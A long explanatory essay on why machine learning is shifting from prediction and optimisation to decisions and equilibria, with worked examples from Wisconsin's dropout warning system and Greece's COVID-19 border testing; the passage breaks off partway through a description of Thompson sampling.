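# Why machine learning is moving from pattern recognition and optimisation to decisions and equilibria

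## The argument and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. To build a spam filter, engineers collect emails that people have already sorted, and an algorithm adjusts the filter until its sorting matches theirs as often as possible. In the 2010s, this method produced speech recognisers, image classifiers and translation systems. It also produced large language models, which first learn to predict the next word of a text. Researchers call this pattern recognition. Its mathematical basis is optimisation, the search for the point at which a function takes its lowest or highest value.

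Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the French research institute Inria and an emeritus professor at Berkeley, thinks this recipe covers only part of what learning systems do. They also make decisions, among people and machines that are making decisions too. In *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from a 2022 summer school, Wadia, Dandi and Jordan (2024) argue that the field's next advances depend "in part" on whether researchers turn from recognising patterns to making decisions, and to problems with many agents. Solving such problems means computing an equilibrium, roughly a state that no party has a reason to leave, rather than an optimum. They would keep the methods that train today's models, which they consider essential at this scale, but they hold that the simplest of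 those methods is no longer the right place to start when designing an algorithm.

Jordan (2018) presented the idea before the notes, in a December talk titled *Machine Learning*. He sorted the field's successes into four generations: back-office work such as fraud detection in the 1990s, recommendation and social media in the 2000s, pattern recognition from 2010, and an "emerging" generation of decisions and markets. He asked whether it is fine for a system to recommend the same film to everyone, then the same restaurant, then the same street to every driver. In a later talk, *The Decision-Making Side of Data Science*, he observed that software libraries were turning pattern recognition into a commodity, and that what counts as a good decision depends on what other decision-makers are doing.

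Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, makes the argument in its broadest form. He distinguishes computational thinking, inferential thinking (reasoning from a sample to unseen cases) and economic thinking, which deals with incentives, hidden knowledge and "solutions expressed as equilibria rather than optima". Academic disciplines already combine pairs of these, and he wants to blend all three. In *Acceptance speech*, given for a BBVA Foundation prize, Jordan (2025) extends the argument to policy, saying that governments should regulate the equilibria that AI systems produce in society, not the algorithms.

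Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist known for showing how hard equilibria are to compute, came to a similar view from complexity theory. In *ALT Highlights*, Bhatia and Rashtchian report on his keynote at a 2021 conference, where he said that deep learning has succeeded largely in settings with a single agent, and that he sees repeating this success in settings with several agents as the next frontier.

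### Learning as the search for a minimum

In supervised learning, the standard form of pattern recognition, each example consists of some features $x$ (the words of an email) and a correct answer $y$ (spam or not). A model $f_\theta$ turns features into a prediction, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, which in a large network number in the billions. The *loss* $\ell$ is the penalty for one wrong prediction. The *risk* is the average loss:

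$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\,] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The expression on the left averages over every case that might ever turn up, which nobody can compute, so in practice engineers average over the $n$ examples they have. To train the model is to look for the $\theta$ with the lowest risk. The usual method is *gradient descent*:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla R(\theta_k)$$

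The gradient $\nabla R$ lists the slope of the risk with respect to each parameter. Subtracting $\eta \nabla R$ from the parameters, where $\eta$ is a small step size, moves them in the direction that lowers the risk fastest. If the risk were $\theta^2$, whose slope is $2\theta$, starting at 1 with $\eta = 0.1$ would give 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on towards the minimum at zero. Wadia and colleagues prove that on a smooth, bowl-shaped function the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps. The risk of a neural network has many dips, so the guarantees extend only to local minima, points lower than everything close by.

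That average rests on two assumptions that engineers rarely state. The first is that the data do not depend on the model: $\theta$ appears in the prediction but not in the process that generates $x$ and $y$. Statisticians usually go further and assume that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). A bank that uses its model to choose borrowers violates the first assumption, because it observes repayment only from the people it lent to, so the old model shapes the data for the new one. The second assumption is that the people described by the data do not find out what the model rewards and change their behaviour in response.

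Jordan's favourite example of a response is drug approval, which he described in a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026). A regulator wants to approve few useless drugs and reject few useful ones. The problem differs from textbook statistics because the data come from pharmaceutical companies, which know things about their drugs that the regulator does not and profit when a useless one is approved. As an invented example, suppose the regulator's test passes 80% of useful drugs and 5% of useless ones. If companies submit a hundred of each, it approves 80 useful drugs and 5 useless ones, so about 6% of approved drugs are useless. Now suppose the companies realise how much they can earn from a useless drug that is approved, and submit a thousand of them alongside the same hundred useful ones. With the same error rates, the test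 approves 50 useless drugs, and their share of approvals rises to 38%.

The test is as accurate as before. A larger trial would lower the 5% chance that a useless drug passes, but the regulator still would not learn what the companies know. This is why Jordan insists that uncertainty due to hidden knowledge does not tend to vanish as the sample grows. He describes a contract as the remedy. If approval is worth a billion dollars to a company, and it must put more than $50 million of its own money into the trial, it loses on average by submitting a drug it knows to be useless. The fee changes which drugs companies submit, something no adjustment of $\theta$ on a fixed dataset could do.

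### What a decision needs beyond a prediction

The problem can arise even without strategic companies. Wadia and colleagues imagine a physician who feeds the results of a patient's annual check-up into a neural network, which returns a risk of 0.71 that the patient will develop a fatal heart condition within five years. The only treatment is pre-emptive heart surgery, and on average people who score 0.7 or higher do develop the condition. A program that merely compared the patient's score with this threshold would schedule the surgery.

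A sensible physician would not stop there. The physician and patient would want to know where the training data came from, whether it included enough people like this patient, and how far off the 0.71 might be. (Jordan similarly complains that language models have no error bars in *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Scaling Theory.) Halfway through the conversation, the patient remembers an uncle who died of a suspected heart condition, a fact that had seemed irrelevant and that the network never received. They would also want to know whether a change of diet and half an hour of swimming a day for six months would lower the risk, and whether it is worth postponing surgery to find out.

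The harms of the disease and the operation are missing too. Let $h$ be the harm of the untreated disease and $c$ the harm of the operation, in the same units, and assume for simplicity that surgery always works. Operating is then the better choice when $0.71 \times h$ is greater than $c$, that is, when the operation is less than 71% as bad as the disease. The proper threshold is the ratio $c/h$, which differs between a fit patient of fifty and a frail one of eighty-five, and the network's training data did not contain it.

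To choose between treatments, the physician needs *counterfactual* probabilities, which describe what would have happened had someone acted differently. A statistician could reasonably call estimating them prediction, since a well-calibrated probability for each course of action, with error bars, would reduce the choice to arithmetic. The surgery case is a thought experiment and does not show that prediction can go no further. But no medical record shows the same patient both with and without the operation. More records of the same kind would make the 0.71 more precise without providing its counterpart for the six months of swimming. That requires an experiment or a defensible substitute for one.

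When a system has to choose actions, it learns a *policy* instead of a prediction. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what is known, such as "operate above 0.7" or "between 0.5 and 0.8, order a second test; above that, operate". Two policies can use the same predictions and yet one can do much more good than the other, so we can't tell which is better from the predictor's accuracy alone.

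For decisions that repeat, researchers measure success by *regret*: how much worse a sequence of choices did than the best single fixed choice in hindsight. If $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss from action $a$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the action actually taken, then after $T$ rounds

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

Suppose a clinic has two drugs for the same illness and a hundred patients. Drug A would cure 70 of them and drug B would cure 50. The clinic does not know this at the outset, so it tries both for a while and cures 64. Its regret is 6, the number of additional patients it would have cured by using drug A from the start. An algorithm has "no regret" when its regret divided by the number of rounds shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

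This measure is harder to apply under competition, because when several parties want the same option, the best one in hindsight may never have been available to all of them. In his talk on decision-making, Jordan therefore measures each agent's regret against its stable match, the partner it would get if everyone were paired so that no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. He reports a bound on this regret in which one agent's losses can grow because another agent experiments more.

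### When the other parties decide too

A *game*, in the technical sense, is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. It consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which every player is playing a best response. The International Mathematical Union's *The Work of Constantinos Daskalakis* describes it as a state in which no agent has an incentive to change strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random.

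An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. Suppose two hospitals can each contribute patient records to a shared diagnostic model. Each contribution improves the model enough to raise both hospitals' payoffs by 2, but cleaning the records lowers the contributor's payoff by 3. In each cell, the first number is hospital A's payoff and the second is hospital B's.

| | B contributes | B withholds |
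|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A withholds** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B contributes, A gets 1 by contributing and 2 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by contributing and 0 by withholding. Withholding is therefore A's best response in both cases, and by symmetry it is B's as well, so the only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both get 0. A single owner of both hospitals, maximising the sum of the payoffs, would choose the top left cell, where both contribute and each gets 1. Two separate owners will not stay there, because either can gain by withholding while the other contributes.

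This game also shows why one should not overstate the contrast between optima and equilibria. Contributing leaves each hospital worse off by exactly 1, whatever the other does, so minimising the number of contributors leads to the equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore the optimum of a function, though not of the function anybody cares about. Some games can be reduced to an optimisation problem in this way, but others cannot. Wadia and colleagues point out that in a *zero-sum game*, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, combining the two players' gradients gives a vector field that is not the gradient of any single function.

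Bhatia and Rashtchian give a simple example. One player picks $x$ between 0 and 1 and wants $(x-y)^2$ to be small, and the other picks $y$ in the same range and wants it to be large. No pair of numbers is stable, because the first player should move closer whenever the numbers differ, and the second should move away whenever they agree. A stable outcome does exist if the players can choose at random. If the second player tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1 and the first plays one half, neither can do better. But when a player is choosing all the parameters of a neural network instead of a single number, choosing at random means maintaining a population of networks.

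Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis therefore studied a weaker goal, a local approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by moving a short distance. They proved that such points always exist in two-player zero-sum games with smooth objectives, provided the distance is short enough. Gradient methods find approximate local minima in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$ and with how sharply the function bends, but to find these equilibria, any method that uses only gradients can need a number of queries exponential in $1/\epsilon$, in the sharpness or in the number of parameters. Among the evidence that other decision-makers change the mathematics, this result is the hardest to dispute because it is a theorem, although it concerns worst cases. Efficient methods exist when the objective is convex for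 the player who minimises and concave for the player who maximises, and plain gradient descent fails there for reasons unrelated to this result.

Computing a Nash equilibrium is no easier in general. In 2006 Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that the problem is complete for a class called PPAD. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in general, and nobody knows an efficient method for any such problem. Progress on approximation has been slow. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. It finds strategies from which neither player could gain more than about 0.3095 by switching. That improves on a barrier of one third that had stood for years, but it is still far from an exact equilibrium, where neither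 player could gain anything.

These results both help Jordan's programme and create a problem for it. Economists often study a market on the assumption that it has already reached equilibrium, but as Wadia and colleagues point out, it is unclear how the participants got there if no efficient procedure finds the equilibrium. They therefore look for classes of game in which equilibria are tractable. One way to reach equilibrium is through repeated adjustment by *no-regret* players. As *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) recounts, such players approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and a weaker kind of equilibrium in games with more players. The result requires each player's payoff to be a concave function of its own choice (shaped like a single hill), and payoffs that run through a deep neural network are not concave. In practice, according to 2023 slides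 from Harvard CMSA, a mathematics centre, gradient descent settles down with one learner but tends to cycle or turn chaotic with several.

### Three claims

Jordan's argument combines three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. One is that prediction is not enough for decisions. A system that predicted accurately and that people used as intended, but that improved nothing, would support this claim. Cases where applying a simple threshold to a good prediction worked as well as any more elaborate method would count against it.

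Another claim is that the presence of other decision-makers changes the mathematics. The theorems above establish that it can. Whether it does in a given application depends on whether people respond, how fast, and how much is at stake for them. If they barely react, game theory adds nothing, because an engineer can treat them as part of a fixed environment, minimise the average loss and retrain occasionally.

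The remaining claim, that the field is moving this way, has the weakest support in Jordan's own words. Much of his writing is about where research ought to go. He called the generation of decisions and markets "emerging" in 2018, and in a 2026 interview he said that economics and machine learning "have almost never met" and that too little work existed for him to have "tons and tons of great examples" (Machine Learning Street Talk). The fullest example of a working market in his 2025 paper is United Masters, a company that connects musicians with listeners and brands, and he sits on its board. But he concedes in the same paper that the study of multiple agents in computer science is not new. In 2021 Daskalakis could already point to AlphaGo, which plays Go, and Libratus, which plays poker, as systems trained using game theory. Both play games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and neither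 had to deal with patients, regulators or markets.

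## Dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools: an accurate prediction is not yet a decision

In 2012 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). It is a simple first case because one authority produces the predictions, students have little to gain by gaming them, and the model is trained in the standard way, by minimising average loss over past data. How to use a student's score to help that student remains an open question.

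DEWS estimated the probability that a student in the middle grades would finish high school within four years of entering it. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of the department's data. DEWS used more than 40 features, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school, state test scores, race, family income and the make-up of the student's year group. Every year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results, so the model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

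Schools received a score from 0 to 100 and a risk label for each student. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a help page for school staff, gives the dividing line as 78.5. Each score had a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most students. A student whose score plus margin fell below 78.5 was labelled "high risk", so the cutoff was usually near 75.5. Students whose margin of error included 78.5 were labelled "moderate", and the rest "low". Each year, about 11% of students were labelled high risk and 6% moderate.

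High school counsellors used the label to sort their incoming ninth-graders. The department recommended, but did not require, that they attend to the high-risk students first. The label came with no particular treatment, so one school might respond with tutoring and another with counselling. About two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, but login records don't show what they did next.

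### An accurate forecast with an uncertain effect

Perdomo and colleagues compared the risk labels of about 215,000 eighth-graders with what later happened to them. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, against 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. When a student who graduated on time was paired at random with one who did not, the on-time graduate had the higher score about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

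The scores were less reliable as probabilities. A forecast is *calibrated* if about 90% of the students it gives a 90% chance of graduating do graduate. DEWS consistently underestimated students' chances. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant 60% of similar past students had graduated on time, but about 80% of non-White students with scores near 60 graduated. White students who graduated at the same rate had scores near 35. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White students before non-White students who were equally at risk. Perdomo and colleagues call the general underestimation benign, because higher scores still went with higher graduation rates, but they want the department to fix the gap between groups.

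To know whether the label helped a particular student, we would need to know two results, which statisticians call *potential outcomes*. Let $Y(\text{high})$ be 1 if the student would graduate on time after getting the high-risk label, and 0 otherwise. Let $Y(\text{moderate})$ be the same student's result under the moderate label. The effect of the high-risk label, compared with the moderate one, is $Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate})$. As with the heart patient, only one of the two results ever happens. We can estimate the average effect if the groups are comparable, but the high-risk and moderate groups as a whole are not, because the high-risk students were already less likely to graduate on time.

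Near the cutoff they are comparable. A student with a score of 75.4 is much like one with 75.6, but gets a different label and so a different place in the queue. If graduation rates jump between them, the label is the likely cause. This method is a *regression discontinuity design*, and it estimates

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid \text{score at the cutoff}\,].$$

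Perdomo and colleagues took the 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff in districts that used the system, fitted a line to the graduation results on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Moving from the low-risk to the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1, and both intervals include zero.

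An effect of 4.8 points would matter a good deal, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the estimate halved, to 2.4 points, when the researchers widened the window to two points on either side. The study was also too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Even a true effect of 7 points would have reached statistical significance only about half the time.

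The comparison is also narrow, because it only compares the effects of different labels on students near the cutoff. It doesn't measure the effect on a student with a score of 30, or how schools would have fared without DEWS. So we can't tell from the Wisconsin data whether schools ignored the labels, acted on them to no effect, or helped a little. The data do show that a system can sort students accurately for years without it being clear whether they benefit.

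Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. In a federal experiment with 73 schools, summarised by Perdomo and colleagues, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but did not change suspensions or the share of students with low grades. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. That trial tested predictions and advising together.

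The Wisconsin data support a possible jump in graduation of uncertain size, but later papers differ on what the estimate shows. Liu and colleagues write that it "suggested weak or null effects", although the interval reaches 11.6 points, so the effect could be strong. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, write that the study shows a "discontinuous jump" in graduation at the cutoff. Yet in the abstract of the conference version they cite, published under the original title, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) still say that their analysis cannot reliably rule out the absence of any positive effect.

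Farina and Perdomo also express the jump as a formula, in which students above the cutoff graduate much less often than students at or below it. The formula makes sense only for students right at the cutoff. As written, it compares all students above the cutoff with all the others, and the students above it, who were rated low-risk, graduated far more often. This doesn't affect their theorem, which is about models that change their own data and assumes nothing about how people respond to predictions.

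### Did schools need individual scores?

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether a cruder system would have done as well. They trained two models on about 160,000 students, one using every feature and the other using only facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores and median income. On a further 40,000 students, they looked at the 11% whom each model rated most at risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the full model's group and 68% in the school-level model's group.

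They argue that this gap makes no difference to the number of graduates. Suppose help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless that chance is already close to 100%. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is 7,150 students, and helping them yields roughly 360 more graduates whichever model picks them. Even the full model gave no student in the school-level group more than an 85% chance of graduating, so all of them had room for the 5-point gain.

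This comparison assumes that help has the same effect on every student. Suppose instead that it enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise miss on-time graduation to graduate on time. The full model's group has more such students, so helping it would yield about 350 extra graduates a year, compared with 285 for the school-level group, a gain of about 65 from using individual scores. The school-level group could also benefit more, because its students had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues think students so close to graduating on time may respond better to help. The value of the extra accuracy therefore depends on how much help would benefit each group. Nobody has measured this, and the estimates at the cutoff are far too imprecise to show which group would benefit more.

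School-level predictions allow other actions, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo told the technology news outlet The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". But it misses struggling students in good schools. Poverty and dropout in Wisconsin are also heavily concentrated in a few urban districts, and the researchers warn against applying the finding to places where this is not the case.

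The state withdrew DEWS on 12 October 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told administrators in a letter that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of schools and students. The on-time graduation rate has since risen, reaching 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the measure began in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. The students who graduated on time that year had received DEWS scores as eighth-graders, and nobody knows how they would have done without them, so the rise should not be credited to the withdrawal.

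### Choosing by risk and choosing by effect

A school deciding whether to tutor a student needs two probabilities. Let $r_0(x)$ be the risk that a student with features $x$ drops out without help, and $r_1(x)$ the risk with help. Let $v$ be the value of preventing one dropout and $c$ the cost of helping one student. Without help the expected loss is $v\,r_0(x)$, and with help it is $v\,r_1(x) + c$. Helping is the better choice when the second is smaller, which means

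$$r_0(x) - r_1(x) > \frac{c}{v}.$$

The left side is the expected effect of helping. If places are limited and cost the same for everyone, the school should fill them in order of effect, largest first, and stop when the effect falls below $c/v$. Now take two students, with invented numbers.

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student A** | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
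| **Student B** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The place goes to A if the school ranks students by risk, but to B if it ranks them by the effect of help. Helping a hundred students like A prevents 2 dropouts, while helping a hundred like B prevents 20. If help costs $3,000 per student and the school values a prevented dropout at $50,000, then $c/v$ is 0.06 and only B passes the test. A more accurate risk model would not correct a choice based on risk, because the predicted risks of 0.90 and 0.50 are already exactly right. A school that thinks the student in most trouble has the first claim can put a higher value on A's graduation, but that value would have to be more than ten times B's before A came first.

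According to Perdomo and colleagues, officials chose the department's threshold of 78.5 to put a suitable number of students in each category. The threshold had no connection with $c/v$.

A DEWS score reflects what happened to similar students in the past, including the effect of any help they got, so it is not even an estimate of $1 - r_0(x)$. Suppose that students with a certain record always received tutoring and 90% of them graduated, but only 70% would have done so without it. The model gives the next such student a score of 90. If the school concludes that these students don't need tutoring and stops providing it, 20 fewer out of every hundred will graduate. For this reason, Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* that when predictions are used to allocate help, the target is typically a counterfactual outcome. Estimating one requires an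 experiment, a natural experiment like the cutoff, or careful use of records from past decisions, which the COVID-19 tests at the Greek border will illustrate.

A dropout warning that works can also make the forecast look wrong, because the student gets help and graduates. Conversely, if doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts a bad outcome, withholding it may cause that outcome and make the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows formally how models can do harm in this way, and recommends judging them by changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

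Estimating effects doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the estimates. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that used estimated effects to suggest the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but they largely ignored it.

### When a good prediction is enough

For some decisions, all of this is beside the point. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer made the case in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). They contrast a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with one deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. Both care about rain. The second needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the first needs only a forecast, because umbrellas have no influence on the weather. If $a$ is the action, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi(a, Y)$ the payoff, a small change in the action changes the payoff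 by

$$\frac{d\pi}{da} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{dY}{da}.$$

The first term is the direct value of the action. For an umbrella, this depends on whether it rains, so a forecast of $Y$ provides the missing information. The second term contains $dY/da$, the effect of the action on the outcome, which is zero for the umbrella. Hip and knee replacement is a practical example. Patients go through a painful recovery to gain years of better movement, so the operation is a poor choice for someone who will soon die of another cause. A good forecast of mortality can identify such patients without estimating how the operation affects survival, as long as that effect is small.

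Prediction is therefore enough if the action does not change the predicted outcome, the decision-maker knows what the action is worth under each outcome, and the records contain outcomes for the kind of people the decision concerns. When help does change the outcome, ranking by risk still picks the right people if the effect grows with the risk, as it would if tutoring prevented the same fraction of dropouts at every level of risk. Students A and B do not meet this condition, because help removes about 2% of A's risk and 40% of B's. Even where the condition holds, the school has to know the size of the effect to decide whether tutoring is worth paying for.

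When decision-makers can't influence an outcome, one calibrated forecast can serve many of them with different stakes, even if the forecaster knows nothing about their costs. Fruit growers, for example, can cover their crop against frost. As with the heart operation, each should act when the chance of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the harm it prevents. On nights when a calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of frost, frost comes 30% of the time. A grower whose ratio is 0.1 should cover the crop on those nights, one whose ratio is 0.5 should not, and neither could do better with any other rule based on the forecast alone.

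Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, so a system that gave every student a score of 90 would be roughly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to help. Forecasts must also distinguish students at higher risk from those at lower risk, and be calibrated within any group that a decision-maker treats separately. DEWS was miscalibrated for some groups, which mattered because the department let schools set their own thresholds. A school that acted on scores below 60 would have included White students whose real chance of graduating was above 80%.

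If help changes a student's outcome, a school needs two calibrated forecasts, one with help and one without. A single forecast that accounts for its own influence is not a substitute. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a student will fail may be accurate because it led the school to give up on the student.

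### Training the predictor on the decision

If a prediction matters only through the decision it leads to, one could train the model on the decision directly. Researchers call this *decision-focused learning*. The usual approach has two stages: fit a model to make its prediction errors small, then choose the action that would be best if the predictions were true. In decision-focused learning, the training loss is the cost of the chosen action under what really happened. If $s$ is the unknown quantity, $f_\theta(x)$ the prediction, $a^*(\hat{s})$ the best action for a predicted value $\hat{s}$, and $U$ the payoff, training looks for the parameters that maximise

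$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a^*(f_\theta(x)),\, s)\,].$$

For students A and B, help has effects of 0.02 and 0.20. One model predicts effects of 0.12 and 0.10, so each prediction is off by 0.10 and the only place goes to A. Another model predicts 0.25 and 0.60. Its errors are much larger, at 0.23 and 0.40, but the place goes to B, who benefits more. Ordinary training would select the first model because its predictions are more accurate, while decision-focused training would select the second because it leads to the better choice of student.

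Decision-focused learning is hard to train by gradient descent. A small change in $\theta$ usually leaves the choice between A and B unchanged, so the slope of the payoff is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for adjusting $\theta$. Researchers therefore use smoother substitutes for the payoff. A more basic limit is that training requires the true $s$ for past cases. For tutoring, $s$ is the effect on each student, which no school has ever observed. Decision-focused learning makes better use of outcome data, but it does not supply these missing effects.

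With a single decision-maker, a perfect prediction always leads to the best decision. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, show that this can fail when others respond to the decision. In their example, a ranger predicts where elephants will be and commits to a patrol plan. Poachers, who know where the elephants are, observe the plan and choose where to strike. The model affects how the poachers react but not where the elephants go, so it does not change the data it learns from. Handina and colleagues prove that a prediction closer to the truth can leave the ranger worse off than one further away, under every symmetric measure of distance. Small errors matter little until they shift the patrol past the point where poachers switch targets.

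They also prove that in some games the truth is not the best prediction. In an invented example, two firms sell the same product at a price equal to $s$ minus their combined output, and production is free. At the Nash equilibrium each makes $s/3$ units. If $s$ is 12, each makes 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Suppose the first firm wrongly predicts 18 and makes 6. Its rival, which knows the true $s$ and observes the 6, does best by making 3. The price falls to 3, but the first firm now earns 18. It gained because it had committed to a large output and its rival cut back in response. A firm that knew $s$ was 12 and foresaw that response would also have chosen 6, so the gain does not require a wrong prediction.

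Handina and colleagues tested the idea in two simulated security games, one built on GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park and the other on passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations. Their best method alternates between training on prediction error and training on the defender's payoff, and keeps a new version only if it raises that payoff on held-out data. In the elephant game, its average prediction error was about four times that of the two-stage approach (0.458 against 0.110), yet it cut the defender's average loss from 0.83 to 0.17. Its error was also larger in the subway game, where the loss fell by only about 8%, from 13.6 to 12.6. The attackers in both games knew the true state and responded to it perfectly, which real poachers would find difficult.

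## COVID-19 tests at the Greek border: choosing which data to collect

When Greece reopened its borders to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one arriving household in six for COVID-19, and it would never find out whether untested travellers were infected. Its position was harder than that of Wisconsin, which eventually learned whether each student had graduated, whatever DEWS had predicted. Greece's choice of whom to test determined both which infections it caught that day and how much it knew about the next day's arrivals. Wadia and colleagues have this kind of problem in mind when they describe a prediction as one part of a process in which the decision-maker also plans what data to gather next.

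From 6 August to 1 November 2020, Greece used a program called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19 at all 40 of its points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built Eva with Greek epidemiologists and officials. Their 2021 *Nature* paper, *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describes how they did so and estimates how many infections Eva caught that simpler rules would have missed.

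### From a travel form to a test

At least a day before arrival, one member of each household filled in a form with their country and region of origin, age group and gender. Each day in August and September, about 42,000 households did so, and Greece could carry out about 5,400 tests. Buying more laboratory machines would have taken three to six months.

Eva sorted travellers into types, mostly by country. Once a week, it used a regression on recent results to find regions with more infections than the rest of their country, so that travellers from Madrid, for example, could become a separate type. Age and gender never helped predict infection, probably because one person's form covered a whole family. Overnight, Eva estimated the infection rate of each type, decided how many travellers of each type to test at each port, and picked those travellers at random. They gave a sample on arrival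 and isolated until the result came back 24 to 48 hours later.

Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected, so the share of a country's recent tests that came back positive, the obvious estimate of the infection rate among its travellers, was very inaccurate. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues put the estimate's typical error at 1.8 percentage points. This was nine times the typical infection rate, so assuming that nobody was infected would have been more accurate.

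### What goes wrong when a system follows the averages

Suppose one group of travellers, A, has had 10 infections in 500 tests, an average of 2%, and another, B, has had none in 20. A system that always tests the group with the higher average will give every further test to A. But if B's true rate were 4%, twice A's average, the chance of 20 negative results would still be $0.96^{20}$, or about 44%. The system's estimate for B could easily be wrong, and it will never be corrected because the system has stopped testing B.

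If the system overestimates a group's infection rate, it tests that group heavily and the new results bring the estimate down, but an underestimate persists because no new data arrive. If the true rates are 2% in group A and 4% in group B, every 100 tests given to A instead of B miss two infections on average, so the regret after 10,000 such tests is 200. Regret per test stays at 0.02 however long the system runs, so this is not a no-regret method.

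This is a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chooses. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler learns nothing about the machines they don't play. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on the evidence so far, and *exploration* means choosing another one to learn more about it. In the basic problem, the machines don't change and no other learner competes for them.

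Insurers have the same difficulty with fraud. They typically investigate the claims that a model rates most likely to be fraudulent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that this can prevent the model from ever learning which claims are really fraudulent. The paper proposes picking claims at random instead, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud. Suspicious claims are still the most likely to be investigated, but the others can be picked too.

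### Thompson sampling, step by step

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a method that explores more when more is uncertain. It chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is the best.

For infection rates, the program describes its uncertainty about each group with a *Beta distribution*, written Beta($a$, $b$). Here $a$ counts infections and $b$ counts negative tests, and both include a small starting allowance. The average of the distribution is $a/(a+b)$, and the distribution narrows as tests accumulate. Suppose both groups start at Beta(1, 49), as if the program had already seen one infection in 50 tests. After the results above, A is at Beta(11, 539), with an average of 2.0%, and B is at Beta(1, 69), with an average of 1.4%. The program then repeats four steps:

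1. Draw one random infection rate for each group from its distribution.
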